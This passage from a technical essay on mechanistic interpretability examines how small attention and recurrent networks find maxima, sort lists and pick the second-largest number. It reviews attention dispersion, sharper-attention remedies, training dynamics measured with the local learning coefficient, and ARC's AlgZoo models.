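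A head in the second layer finds the full record because positions with more marks get higher attention scores. When the solver forced this head to attend to the last position other than b or f, accuracy was 1.000. Forcing it to attend to the first such position reduced accuracy to 0.002. Reordering the symbols changes the vectors inside the model but not the count.

The first layer gathers the symbols c, e, i and j without using their order. At the answer position, each of the same four heads instead attends to a different one of these symbols. The query comes from the fixed answer token and there are no positional encodings, so by the argument for Puzzle 1a, the result doesn't depend on where the symbols are in the sequence.

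## Why longer lists are harder

Since softmax weights sum to one, every extra number in a list takes some attention away from the largest. Whether the model still answers correctly depends on the slope and on how many other numbers are close to the maximum.

### The worst-case list

Suppose the largest number, m, appears once in a list of k numbers, and the other k − 1 numbers are all m − 1. With slope s, the attention score of m is higher by s, so its exponential is e^s times as large as each of the others. The weight on m is therefore

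w = e^s / (e^s + k − 1)

The copies of m − 1 share the remaining 1 − w. With ideal copying, as in the hand-built model, the head answers m only if w is more than half, which means

e^s > k − 1

The four-number models of Gross and colleagues have an average slope of 1.236. Since e^1.236 is about 3.44, an ideal head with this slope can handle lists of four but not lists of five.

| List | Weight on 42 | Total weight on the 41s | Answer |
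|---|---|---|---|
| 42, 41, 41, 41 | 3.44 / 6.44 = 53% | 47% | 42 |
| 42, 41, 41, 41, 41 | 3.44 / 7.44 = 46% | 54% | 41 |

An ideal head that passes the worst-case list also passes every other list of the same length. A number d below the maximum wins only if it occurs more than e^(sd) times as often as the maximum, where s is the slope. At a slope of 1.236, the next lower number must occur more than 3.4 times as often as the maximum, and the one below it about 12 times as often.

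The required slope for a list of k numbers is ln(k − 1), which grows slowly, from 1.39 for five numbers to 2.94 for 20 and 6.91 for 1,000. Doubling the length of a long list adds about 0.69.

Trained models don't copy ideally. In the four-number models, attending to a number raises that number's logit by about 21.7 more than it raises the other logits on average. If this margin also held between neighbouring numbers, 42 would lead 41 by about 1.5 on the list of four and trail it by about 1.6 on the list of five. The direct path's entries average 2.5 in size and slightly favour larger numbers, so they could change either result. The four-number models can't be tested on the list of five, because they have positional encodings for only four positions.

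A more general limit requires no assumption about copying. If the scores in a list of n numbers span at most B, each other number's exponential is at least e^(−B) times that of the maximum. The weight on a single maximum is then at most

1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−B))

In the worst-case list, B equals the slope and the head reaches this limit exactly. A list of one 63 and nineteen 0s is far easier, because the scores of 63 and 0 differ by almost 78 at slope 1.236. If B stays fixed, the limit falls towards zero as the list grows.

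*Sessa* (2026), a paper on a variant of attention, proves that a single maximum in a list of n numbers gets at least 1 − δ of the attention if its score leads the next-highest by at least ln((n − 1)/δ). A lead of 5.7 is enough to give the maximum 99 percent of the attention in any list of four, and a lead of 11.5 is enough in any list of 1,000.

### Models trained on longer lists

The other 604 models that Gross and colleagues trained cover four settings, with 151 models in each. The last two columns of the table show what an ideal head would need for the worst-case list, and how often it would fail on random lists if its slope were still 1.236.

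| List length | Possible numbers | Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) | Slope needed | Failures at slope 1.236 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 0.9990 ± 0.0018 | 1.39 | 1 in 3.4 million |
| 10 | 64 | 0.9988 ± 0.0013 | 2.20 | 1 in 90,000 |
| 10 | 128 | 0.9972 ± 0.0031 | 2.20 | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 20 | 64 | 0.995 ± 0.015 | 2.94 | 1 in 4,800 |

Accuracy falls as lists get longer, as expected from the slope, but the slope explains little of the drop. The models for lists of 20 make mistakes on about 1 list in 200, roughly 24 times as often as an ideal head with the old slope. Imperfect copying may matter more, since longer lists draw more attention away from the maximum and the side effects on other logits add up. The standard deviation across models is three times the average error, so a few poor models probably account for much of the error.

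Results from the models with 128 possible numbers support the same conclusion. These models are less accurate than those with 64, even though near-ties are rarer and an ideal head would be more accurate. The drop is more likely to come from having to copy twice as many numbers, with fewer training examples of each, than from near-ties.

We can't tell from these accuracies whether training produced steeper slopes for longer lists. The worst case would have contributed little to any such change, because it covers only 315 of the 1.07 billion lists of five. A training run of 384,000 random lists, the number used for the four-number models, would have about an 11 percent chance of including at least one of them. Very long random lists are easy again because the maximum repeats. Among 1,000 random numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16 copies of 63 and about as many of 62, so even a shallow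 slope is enough.

### A model for lists of one to ten numbers

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Transformers*, Thaker (2025) trained a single model on lists of different lengths. The model had one layer, one head and no MLP, with the same 32 dimensions and 64 possible numbers as the earlier models. Each list contained one to ten random numbers, with zeros filling the remaining places. The model reached about 99.92 percent accuracy on lists outside the training set.

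The padding zeros can't change the right answer because 0 is the smallest number. But with padding, the head always receives ten tokens, so the experiment doesn't test how attention changes with sequence length. Nine in ten lists end with a padding zero, which makes the query nearly constant, much as an answer token would.

Padding also makes one worst-case list common. A list containing only a 1 becomes a 1 followed by nine 0s, which an ideal head gets right only if its slope between 0 and 1 is above 2.20. About 1 in 640 training lists has this form, so training favors separating 1 from 0 far more than it would with random lists of ten. The test probably left this case out, because Thaker excluded every list used in training, and a training set of a few thousand lists would contain nearly all 64 one-number lists.

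Thaker's models for fixed lists of two or three numbers did worse, at about 96 percent. One model answered 53 for the list [53, 54] and 49 for the list [49, 53]. The scores of these numbers were probably nearly equal or in the wrong order. A picture of one failure shows attention split between the two numbers. List length can't explain these mistakes, since an ideal head with any positive slope gets every two-number list right.

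Thaker suggests that the fixed-length models saw too few pairs of close numbers in training, because some of them were in the test set instead. In the variable-length data, 44 and 45 can still appear together in a longer training list even if the test set contains the list 44, 45.

The evidence for the mechanism is a set of attention pictures for single lists. In the variable-length model, positions tend to attend to the largest number so far, and Thaker concludes that the model keeps track of a running maximum. But a one-layer model can't carry that maximum forward, because only the attention from the last position affects the answer. Thaker leaves analyzing the weights to future work, so the study doesn't directly show that the head copies the number it attends to.

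Thaker also trained models to compare two numbers of up to five digits, with one token per digit and separator tokens before each number and before the answer. A model with one layer and one head reached about 60 percent accuracy. Its mistakes mixed digits from both numbers, such as answering 81826 for 80828 and 31326. With two layers and two heads, accuracy rose to almost 100 percent. This fits the earlier argument that a model needs one step to join the digits of a number and another to compare numbers, although Thaker also changed the number of heads.

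### Lists longer than any in training

Thaker and Gross et al. tested their models on the list lengths they had trained them for. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos et al., 2024) proves that as a trained model receives more items than it saw in training, its attention must eventually spread out, which the paper calls dispersion.

Their proof starts with a softmax that divides every score by a temperature θ, which is 1 in the models described so far. A lower temperature has the same effect as a steeper slope. If the scores of n items span at most B, every weight satisfies

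(1/n) · e^(−B/θ) ≤ wᵢ ≤ (1/n) · e^(B/θ)

Both limits shrink in proportion to 1/n, so no item can keep a fixed share of the attention as the list grows.

To extend this to whole transformers, Veličković and colleagues showed that the scores stay within fixed limits. A finite vocabulary has only finitely many embeddings, so the embeddings are bounded. An MLP is continuous, so it maps a bounded set to another bounded set. Attention only averages vectors, so it can't produce anything outside the range of its inputs. Queries and keys therefore stay bounded at every layer, however long the input is. The theorem applies to every head that attends to the whole input, as long as the weights are fixed and the temperature stays above zero. It doesn't rule out training another model with a steeper slope for a longer list.

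Dispersion must also cause wrong answers. If a list contains one large number and more and more copies of a smaller one, the weight on the large number eventually falls below what the computer's arithmetic can represent. A one-head model then gives the same answer as it would without the large number. The correct answers to the two lists differ, so at least one of the model's answers is wrong. An ideal copying head fails much earlier, when the weight on the large number falls below half.

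The length at which this happens depends on the range of scores. Veličković and colleagues ran the language model Gemma 2B on about 4,000 tokens of computer code and found that the range varied from 2.28 to 14.78 across its heads, averaging 5.69. By the limit above, a head with the average range could put at most about 7 percent of its attention on one token, while the head with the widest range could put more than 99 percent there.

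They then trained a small network with one attention head on a version of the maximum task. Each item had a random priority between 0 and 1 and belonged to one of ten classes, and the network had to name the class of the item with the highest priority. An MLP processed each item before attention, and another produced the answer afterwards. Training used sets of 5 to 16 items. Averaged over ten runs, accuracy fell steadily as the sets grew:

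| Items | Softmax | Adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 128 | 89.7% | 89.9% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

Guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. The attention pictures show that attention is focused sharply on the right item when there are 16 items but is spread nearly evenly on the largest sets.

Longer lists make this task harder, in a way they don't for whole numbers, because the two highest priorities get closer together. The average gap between them in a list of n items is 1/(n + 1), so it shrinks from 0.059 with 16 items to 0.00006 with 16,384. If the score rises evenly by R over the whole range of priorities, the top item's attention weight is roughly 1/(1 + n/R). With R = 160, the top item gets about 91 percent of a head's attention in a list of 16 items and about 1 percent in a list of 16,384.

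Adaptive temperature, the remedy in the table, sharpens attention after training without changing the model's weights. The program measures the entropy of the attention weights, which is higher when attention is more spread out. A fitted formula converts the entropy into a temperature, which the program applies only if it is below 1. At an entropy of 2, about that of an even spread over seven items, the formula roughly doubles every score.

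The gain never exceeds four percentage points. Veličković and colleagues call the method ad hoc and say their theorem still applies to it. They advise against setting the temperature to zero in a trained model, because the highest score sometimes belongs to the wrong item. A softer average can still give the right item enough weight to produce the correct answer.

The method also needed changes for ordinary text, where many numbers span several tokens and focusing on a single token would lose part of the number. When Veličković and colleagues trained Gemma 2B further with adaptive temperature already in place, the method improved performance on nearly all of 30 algorithmic tasks.

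### Making attention sharper as lists grow

A more direct remedy is to make the scores grow with the length of the list. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) proposes multiplying every score by c · ln n, where c is a learned constant. On the worst-case list, the exponential of the maximum's score is then n^(cs) times that of each other number's score. If c · s is at least 1, this ratio exceeds n − 1, and an ideal head answers correctly at any length. With c = 1 and the slope of 1.236, the maximum gets about 84 percent of the attention in a worst-case list of 1,000. The theorem of Veličković and colleagues no longer applies, because the range of scores increases with n.

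*Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) identifies log n as the critical scaling factor in a simplified model of attention, where n is the number of tokens. With a much smaller factor, all tokens collapse towards the same direction. With a much larger one, attention leaves each token unchanged and no longer combines information. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) describes how attention near this scale concentrates on a number of tokens that doesn't grow with the input.

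But log n isn't the right factor for every set of scores. Hayase and Karakida (2026) show in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* that the sharpness needed depends on how many competitors lie within each distance of the maximum. This explains why earlier analyses arrived at different factors, from the square root of log n to the square of log n.

In the maximum-retrieval task, the next-largest numbers get closer to the maximum as the list grows, so R must grow roughly in proportion to n. If R grew only in proportion to log n, going from 16 items to 16,384 would multiply it by 3.5. In the example above, R would rise from 160 to 560, and the top item would get about 3 percent of the attention.

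Another approach replaces softmax with a function that can give some items exactly zero weight. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, use a family of such functions called α-entmax:

wᵢ = [(α − 1)aᵢ − τ]₊^(1/(α − 1))

Here aᵢ is the attention score, the subscript + replaces negative values with zero, and τ is the threshold that makes the weights sum to one. As α approaches 1, the function becomes softmax. With softmax, an extra item always takes weight from the others, but with α above 1, an item with a low enough score takes none.

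With α = 2, the maximum gets all the attention whenever its score leads the others by at least 1, so the slope of 1.236 would be enough for a worst-case list of any length. With α = 1.5, the value Vasylenko and colleagues used in their experiments, the lead must be at least 2 to guarantee this. The same slope would then be enough for worst-case lists of up to about 63 numbers, compared with four under softmax.

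A fixed sparse function can also give zero weight to too many items, because the range of random scores tends to widen as a list grows. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore added a scaling factor that each head learns to adjust to the input's length and content. With this change, accuracy on maximum retrieval stayed above 60 percent at 4,096 items.

A simpler sparse method keeps only the highest scores and applies softmax to those. *DashAttention* (2026) notes that this prevents dispersion. If a head kept the four highest scores, every longer worst-case list would reduce to the four-number case, and the maximum would get 53 percent of the attention. But a fixed cutoff works poorly when more items matter. On a task of looking up several stored items, Vasylenko and colleagues found that keeping the 32 highest scores gave 6.2 percent accuracy at four times the training length, while ordinary softmax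 was still perfect.

Designers of large models face the same choices. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) argues that dispersion makes models fail to find information in very large collections of text. It studies both length-aware softmax and restricting attention to selected documents. *TabICLv2* (2026), which describes a model for data tables, favours rescaling the scores because alternatives to softmax need specialised code.

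Sharper attention alone can't correct scores that put the wrong item first. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) separates this problem from dispersion. In its softmax networks, the learned scores were off by a few thousandths of the priority range. Such errors hardly matter among 16 items, where the top two are usually much further apart, but among 4,096 items the average gap between the top two is only about 0.0002.

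Mohsenvand's layer instead compares the priorities of items directly. For each item, it counts how many others have a higher priority, then picks the item with a count of zero. It makes these comparisons at zero temperature both in training and in use, so each one adds either one or zero to the count. After training on sets of at most 16 items, the network was right on at least 99.95 percent of sets at every size up to 16,384, in each of ten runs.

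| Method | Accuracy at 4,096 items |
|---|---|
| Softmax, Veličković and colleagues | 22.6% |
| Adaptive temperature, Veličković and colleagues | 24.9% |
| Sparse attention with learned scaling, Vasylenko and colleagues | over 60% |
| Comparisons with a soft count, Mohsenvand | 42% |
| Comparisons at zero temperature, Mohsenvand | at least 99.95% |

The networks differ between studies, but the last two rows are a closer comparison. When Mohsenvand trained the same network with a soft count, accuracy fell to 42 percent at 4,096 items. Switching those trained weights to zero temperature restored accuracy to at least 99.96 percent, so the network had learned the right comparisons and the errors arose only when it added them up. The method needs a lot of memory and computation, because the layer stores information for every pair of items and its computation grows with the cube of the number of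 items.

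## Sorting as repeated selection, and how the heads form in training

A model that can pick one number from a list can sort the list by picking repeatedly. It writes the smallest number first, and after writing a number t, it picks the smallest number in the list that is greater than t. The model adds each output to the end of the sequence, so that output's position becomes the next answer position. If the model sorted from largest to smallest, the first step would be to find the maximum.

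### A query that changes with every output

After the model has written 3 and 5 from the list 8, 3, 12, 5, 10, its next output should be 8. Suppose each number larger than the last output gets a score that falls by 1 for each step away from that output, and every other number gets −20.

| Number in the list | Score after 5 | Weight after 5 | Score after 8 | Weight after 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −20 | 0.000 | −20 | 0.000 |
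| 5 | −20 | 0.000 | −20 | 0.000 |
| 8 | −3 | 0.867 | −20 | 0.000 |
| 10 | −5 | 0.117 | −2 | 0.881 |
| 12 | −7 | 0.016 | −4 | 0.119 |

Once the model writes 8, the score of the 8 in the list drops from −3 to −20, even though its key hasn't changed. The model doesn't need a record of which numbers it has used, because the last output rules out itself and every smaller number.

A rank-one QK table can't sort a list, because its rows can only rank the numbers in one order or its reverse, and sorting needs a different ranking after each output. Finding the maximum needs only one ranking, so the nearly rank-one tables of Gross and colleagues were enough.

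The attention score has to depend on the last output only if attention selects the next number. In principle, a head could instead attend evenly to the whole list to mark which numbers are in it, and the direct path from the last output could favour the nearest numbers above it. Trained models seem to select by attention when the list has no repeats. In *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists*, Bagiński and Kolly (2023) found that their one-layer model attends to numbers greater than the current one, with more weight on closer ones. This pattern was clearest with a single head, while models with more heads learned more complex algorithms.

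### Lists with repeated numbers

At a machine-learning bootcamp in January 2023, Qi and Zhong trained one-layer, one-head sorting models with about 15,000 weights. In the version without repeats, each list held ten different numbers from 0 to 14. The trained head attended mainly to numbers larger than the last one the model had output, and most of all to the smallest of these. The OV circuit copied the numbers the head attended to.

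The QK table's one flaw was that the last output scored higher than numbers six or more above it. Each list contains ten of the fifteen numbers, so the next number is never more than six above the last, and a gap of exactly six occurs in only nine of the 3,003 possible sets. The model sorted those nine correctly too, most likely because it had seen them all in training.

The rule of choosing the smallest number above the last output fails when the list contains repeats. To sort 3, 3, 5, the model must write a second 3 after the first, but the rule gives 5, which is correct only after the second 3. Since the last output is 3 in both cases, the model must also use its position in the output.

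Qi and Zhong found a different algorithm in a model that handled repeats well. It computes the number at place k of the sorted list directly, counting places from 0, as the value of x that maximises

fₖ(x) = Σᵢ min(0, aᵢ − x) + (k + 0.5)x

where the aᵢ are the numbers in the list. For 3, 3, 5, the function has these values:

| x | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
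| 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | −1.5 | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| 6 | −4 | 2 | 8 |

The peaks are at 3, 3 and 5. Going from x to x + 1 adds k + 0.5 and subtracts one for every list number at or below x, so the curve rises until more than k numbers are at or below x. This amounts to counting, so repeated numbers cause no difficulty.

The head implements the sum by attending almost equally to all numbers from 0 to 8. Each number's row in the OV table peaks at that number and slopes away from it in roughly straight lines. Attention to the start token favours larger outputs and grows with k, which supplies the term (k + 0.5)x. The 9 gets less attention, but this doesn't affect the sum because its term, min(0, 9 − x), is zero for every possible output. For the smallest number, at place 0, the model appears to switch to selection and attend more to low numbers.

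*In-Context Learning for Discrete Optimal Transport* proves, more generally, that softmax transformers can approximately sort lists of any length by a mechanism unlike ordinary sorting algorithms.

### Why the causal model did worse

The model that learned the counting method uses bidirectional attention, in which every position can attend to the whole list. It outputs the sorted list at the input positions and has no separate output section. The other models use a causal mask and produce their outputs one at a time after the list.

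| Model | Lists | Final loss | Lists sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, no repeats | ten numbers from 0 to 14 | 0.0006 | all 3,003 sets |
| Causal, repeats | ten numbers from 0 to 9 | 0.015 | 98.6% of random lists, 96.8% of hard lists |
| Bidirectional, repeats | one to ten numbers from 0 to 9 | 0.0003 | 100% in the first tests |

The hard lists contain many repeats and close numbers. Qi and Zhong tested the bidirectional model on another million lists generated the same way, and it got two wrong.

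The causal model's loss was 50 times as high, even though its task should have been easier. Its lists always had ten numbers, and it could attend to its earlier outputs. Given a list of six 8s and four 9s, it output seven 8s and three 9s.

Qi and Zhong argue that picking the next larger number is easier to start learning than counting but harder to get right when numbers repeat. During training, the causal model's QK table first developed the pattern for picking the next larger number. It then shifted towards even attention, but completed the shift only for small numbers. The bidirectional model can't start this way because each position holds an unsorted input number, not the previous output.

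Qi and Zhong tested the idea by giving the causal model's head the same query whatever the last output was. The loss fell to about 0.0003, and the model sorted every test list correctly. The causal model had therefore done worse because it could use the last output in its query, not because of the direction of attention. Qi and Zhong don't report repeat runs from other starting weights, so it's unclear how often training gets stuck in this way.

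### The separator and the two heads of the ARENA model

McDougall's sorting model for the ARENA challenges has two heads and sorts lists with no repeats. A separator token between the unsorted list and the outputs supplies the first query, when there is no previous output to compare with.

McDougall published the solution in the following month's *Mech Interp Challenge*. The separator attends to the smallest number, which mirrors the fixed preference for larger numbers in the maximum models. Each output position then attends to the next larger number in the list. One head handles numbers from about 28 to 37, and the other handles most of the rest.

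When three numbers are close together, the model often attends to the wrong one. After the smallest, it may attend more to the largest than to the middle one, but it still gives the right answer. Vlad K, whose solution McDougall judged the best, found that this is because attending to a number also raises the logits of slightly smaller numbers and lowers those of slightly larger ones.

Suppose the list contains 20, 21 and 22, and the model has just written 20. The heads together put 0.4 of their attention on 21 and 0.6 on 22. If attending to a number adds 10 to its own logit, 4 to the next lower number's and −4 to the next higher number's, the logits are

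21: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4

22: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 4 = 4.4

The model correctly writes 21, although someone looking at a picture of its attention would expect a mistake. It does make mistakes on lists with large jumps between neighbouring numbers, because such jumps are rare in the training data.

### Measuring complexity during training

In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained the ARENA model again and followed it throughout training. Their standard version sorted ten different numbers between 0 and 50. It had a residual stream of 96 dimensions, two heads of 48 dimensions each and layer normalisation. They trained it on 150,000 lists with weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights that don't help to reduce the loss.

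Besides the loss and the QK and OV tables, they tracked the local learning coefficient, or LLC. It measures how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from a minimum. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of that minimum. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^LLC · (−log ε)^(m − 1)

where c is a constant and m is a whole number. A low LLC means that the volume shrinks slowly as ε shrinks, so the minimum lies in a broad basin and the solution counts as simple.

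For example, if a model has two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂², the settings with a loss below ε form a disc of area πε, and the LLC is 1. If the loss is only w₁², the model still has two weights, but the second doesn't affect the loss. Within a fixed range of w₂, the area is then proportional to the square root of ε, and the LLC is 0.5.

Nobody can directly calculate the volume for a model with thousands of weights. Urdshals and Urdshals used gradient descent with added noise to sample weight settings near the current one, and measured how much higher the loss was there on average. They multiplied this rise by n / ln n, which is about 82 for their usual n of 512. An average rise of 0.5 would give an LLC of about 41.

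The LLC is defined only at a minimum, which a model in training never quite reaches, and its estimates depend on the sampling settings. Comparisons between stages are therefore more reliable than individual values. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) reports that changes in the LLC coincided with changes in internal structure and behaviour in a language model and in a transformer trained on regression.

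### How two heads divide the numbers

The standard sorting model went through three stages.

| Stage | Loss | LLC | OV circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial learning | falls steeply | rises quickly | start to copy |
| Overlapping heads | nearly flat | nearly flat | copy overlapping ranges of numbers |
| Vocabulary-splitting | falls further | falls, then levels off | copy separate ranges of numbers |

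Initial learning took about a hundred steps. *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers*, an earlier post on the same work, reports that a one-head version reached 100 percent accuracy around step 100, but its local learning coefficient (LLC) began to fall only around step 1,000, so changes after the first stage would not have been visible from accuracy alone.

Urdshals and Urdshals use the slope of the attention scores to explain the separate ranges. If the score falls by g for each step up from the last output, two candidates that are δ apart differ in score by gδ. If the typical gap halves, the slope must double to separate neighbours equally well. The heads can make their slopes steeper, relative to the overall size of their QK tables, by dividing the numbers into more, shorter ranges.

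The measurements fit this account. The researchers calculated each model's average slope, relative to the size of its QK entries, and multiplied it by the mean gap in the model's training lists. A line fitted to this product rises only from about 0.48 to 0.54 as the mean gap goes from 2.3 to 18.3. But they did not test whether changing a trained model's slopes changes its ability to separate close numbers.

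The fall in the LLC suggests that separate ranges are a simpler solution than overlapping ones. Splitting also occurred without weight decay, though less cleanly, so pressure towards small weights can't be the only cause. However, the LLC also fell slightly in the one-head model, where no split between heads is possible. The earlier post reports no conclusive evidence that the split caused the drop.

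With three heads, only two divided the numbers between them, and the third came to lower the logits of the numbers it attended to. With four heads, one eventually did most of the sorting across the whole range. This resembles the Puzzle 1a model, in which one of four heads attends to the maximum on every list, although nobody has published that model's training history.

### Training data and the final solution

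Two-head models trained on lists with smaller and less varied gaps also developed copy-suppression, Urdshals and Urdshals' term for lowering the logits of attended numbers. At first the heads divided the numbers between them, as before. Then one head's ranges shrank until it stopped copying and began to suppress numbers across the whole vocabulary, while the other head copied them all.

In a separate experiment, they controlled the gaps between neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists:

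| Allowed gaps | Mean gap | Variance | Final solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 6 | 4.0 | 2.0 | one head sorts |
| 2 to 11 | 5.1 | 6.8 | one head sorts |
| 2 to 12 | 5.1 | 7.6 | copy-suppression |
| 2 to 19 | 5.2 | 10.5 | copy-suppression |
| 2 to 21 | 5.2 | 10.8 | vocabulary-splitting |
| 2 to 27 | 5.2 | 11.0 | vocabulary-splitting |

When one head does the sorting, the other head's QK and OV entries are orders of magnitude smaller. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that on such uniform lists, a second head improves the loss too little to withstand weight decay. More varied gaps make the second head useful, first for small corrections and then for handling its own range.

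The boundaries between the outcomes are not fixed. A variance of 3.9 led to vocabulary-splitting in a model with a mean gap of 2.7, but to sorting by one head in a model with a mean gap of 4.8. For some datasets, the outcome also depended on the starting weights, and the table gives the most common one. Urdshals and Urdshals expect the strength of weight decay to move the boundaries too, but did not test this.

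The outcome also depends on the order of training. A vocabulary-splitting model switched to copy-suppression when trained further on lists with small gaps, but a copy-suppression model did not switch back when trained further on the standard lists. The copy-suppression model had a considerably lower LLC, which indicates a broader basin, and the researchers expect a broader basin to be harder to leave.

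Replacing the suppressing head's output with its average left accuracy unchanged but slightly increased the loss and made the model less confident. McDougall and colleagues had found evidence that a similar head in GPT-2 reduces overconfidence. Urdshals and Urdshals propose that such heads can raise or lower a model's confidence, and that they raise it when the model is nearly always right.

They do not fully explain how suppression raises confidence. If both heads attended to the same numbers in the same proportions, lowering each number's logit in proportion to the attention it receives would reduce the right answer's lead. The gain must come from differences between the heads' attention or from effects on the logits of other numbers.

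### Maximum-finding models during training

No published study appears to have followed a maximum-finding model through training. The closest attempt is *How to find the minimum of a list*, a hackathon project by ojorgensen, Miller and colleagues. A reviewer noticed that the loss fell sharply, levelled off and fell sharply again, and suggested examining saved copies of the model from those points. The flat stretch could separate two stages of learning, but the loss curve alone can't show what changed in the model.

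Proofs about related tasks cover part of how the heads form in training. *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context* (2024) analyses a model that has to find the stored example closest to a query and return its label, which also combines selection with copying. With suitable starting weights, training changes only two components of the model's attention weights. *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought* (2026) extends the analysis to several neighbours, but it keeps the value matrix fixed during training, so it can't show whether selection or copying develops first.

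In a maximum model, copying probably has to begin before training can improve the slope. As long as attending to a 7 has the same effect on the logits as attending to a 3, shifting attention between them doesn't change the logits, so training has no reason to prefer the 7. Copying helps even when attention is spread evenly, because it raises the logits of the numbers in the list, including the answer. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) supports this order for other tasks. In most of its experiments with shallow transformers, training worked better when the output layer took one step before attention did than when the two were separated in other ways.

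The sorting models suggest that a maximum model may also keep changing after its answers are right, though not necessarily in the same ways. A maximum model with one head has no work to divide among heads, and its query can stay nearly constant, so it avoids the conflict that held back Qi and Zhong's causal model. To test the predicted order, it would be enough to save one of Gross and colleagues' four-number models at regular intervals during training and measure the slope and the OV diagonal each time. These measurements would show whether copying starts first and whether the slope keeps rising after accuracy levels off.

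## Finding the second-largest number in a tiny recurrent network

A model that sorts from largest to smallest outputs the second-largest number second, when its query already contains the largest. A recurrent network reads the list one number at a time and can't go back, so everything it needs later has to fit into its state, the vector it carries from one step to the next.

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published a collection of very small networks on January 26, 2026. ARC's *AlgZoo* contains models with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on four tasks. The code of candle-mi, an outside software library that can run the models, lists their architectures:

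| Task | Answer | Architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Second-largest number | its position | recurrent |
| Median | its position | recurrent |
| Median | its value | recurrent |
| Longest cycle in a permutation | its length | transformer |

The transformers have two attention layers with one head each, and no MLP. Their input is a rule that maps each place to a place, such as 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 1, and 4 to itself. The longest cycle in this example has length 3.

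ARC has spent by far the most time on the second-largest task. Its post covers three recurrent models and tests them on random numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on zero.

| Numbers in the list | Neurons | Weights | Accuracy | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% |

ARC believes it fully understands the smallest of the three models and more or less understands the middle one. It has put substantial effort into the largest but does not fully understand it.

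### What the state has to hold

For the list 5, 3, 8, 1, 6, the right answer is the fifth position, which holds the 6. One way to find it in a single pass is to keep track of the two largest numbers so far and their positions.

| Number read | Largest so far | Its place | Second-largest so far | Its place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | first | none | none |
| 3 | 5 | first | 3 | second |
| 8 | 8 | third | 5 | first |
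| 1 | 8 | third | 5 | first |
| 6 | 8 | third | 6 | fifth |

When the 8 arrives, the 5 becomes the second-largest number, so the state must already contain the 5's position. After four numbers, the answer still depends on the last one. It is the third position if the last number is above 8, the fifth if it is between 5 and 8, and the first if it is below 5. If the state lacked any of the four quantities, the network would give a wrong answer for some values of the last number.

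Attention avoids this bookkeeping because the whole list stays available. The recurrent networks have to do it, but they have no separate slots for the four quantities. If xₜ is the number they read at step t, the state changes by

hₜ = ReLU(A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ)

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The state starts at zero. After the last number, a third matrix C turns the state into one logit for each place in the list. For 16 neurons and ten numbers, A has 256 weights, B has 16 and C has 160.

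The network applies the same A and B at every step and has no positional encodings, so the state reflects a number's position only through how many times A has acted on the trace that number left.

### ARC's standard for a full explanation

ARC treats an explanation of a model as a mechanistic estimate of its loss or, nearly equivalently, its accuracy. An estimate is mechanistic if it is derived from the model's structure rather than from its results on sample lists, as in the estimator that Wu built for a model that finds the maximum. Such an estimate can still be poor. For a model with ten possible answers, an accuracy of 10 percent is a mechanistic estimate that requires no analysis.

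One of the two ways ARC judges estimates is to compare their squared error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat on models this small. A run of the 432-weight model takes about 2,900 multiplications, so 10,000 runs take about 29 million, and they estimate the model's accuracy with a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic method would have to be at least that precise with the same number of multiplications.

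The other test, surprise accounting, defines what ARC means by full understanding. It adds up the surprise of each fact that the explanation takes from the weights, plus any surprise that remains in the model's true accuracy. A fact with an even chance of being true adds 1 bit, and one with a chance of 1 in 2,048 adds 11 bits. For full understanding, the total must not exceed the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the model. That number is hard to determine, but it can't be more than the number of bits in the weights.

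Neither test requires the explanation to be human-readable. ARC wants algorithms that produce such estimates, and it says its approach is ambitious and mechanistic but may not be interpretability.

### The models with 10 and 32 weights

In a list of two, the second-largest number is the smaller one. ARC's hand-built network finds it by subtraction, using two neurons. One neuron adds each new number, and the other subtracts it. Each neuron also adds the other's previous value and subtracts its own.

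On the list 3, 5, the state is (3, 0) after the first number. The next step gives 5 − 3 = 2 for one neuron and 3 − 5 = −2 for the other, which ReLU turns into (2, 0). The output weights convert this into logits of 2 for the first position and −2 for the second, so the network correctly picks the 3. For the list 5, 3, the final state is (0, 2), so the network picks the second position, which again holds the 3.

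The trained model's weights have the same signs, but their sizes are less tidy. The network has no constant terms, so doubling both numbers doubles the logits and leaves the answer alone. ARC can therefore treat each input as a direction from the centre of a circle. The ReLUs divide the circle into six sectors, and within each one the logit of the second place leads that of the first by

p · x₁ − q · x₂

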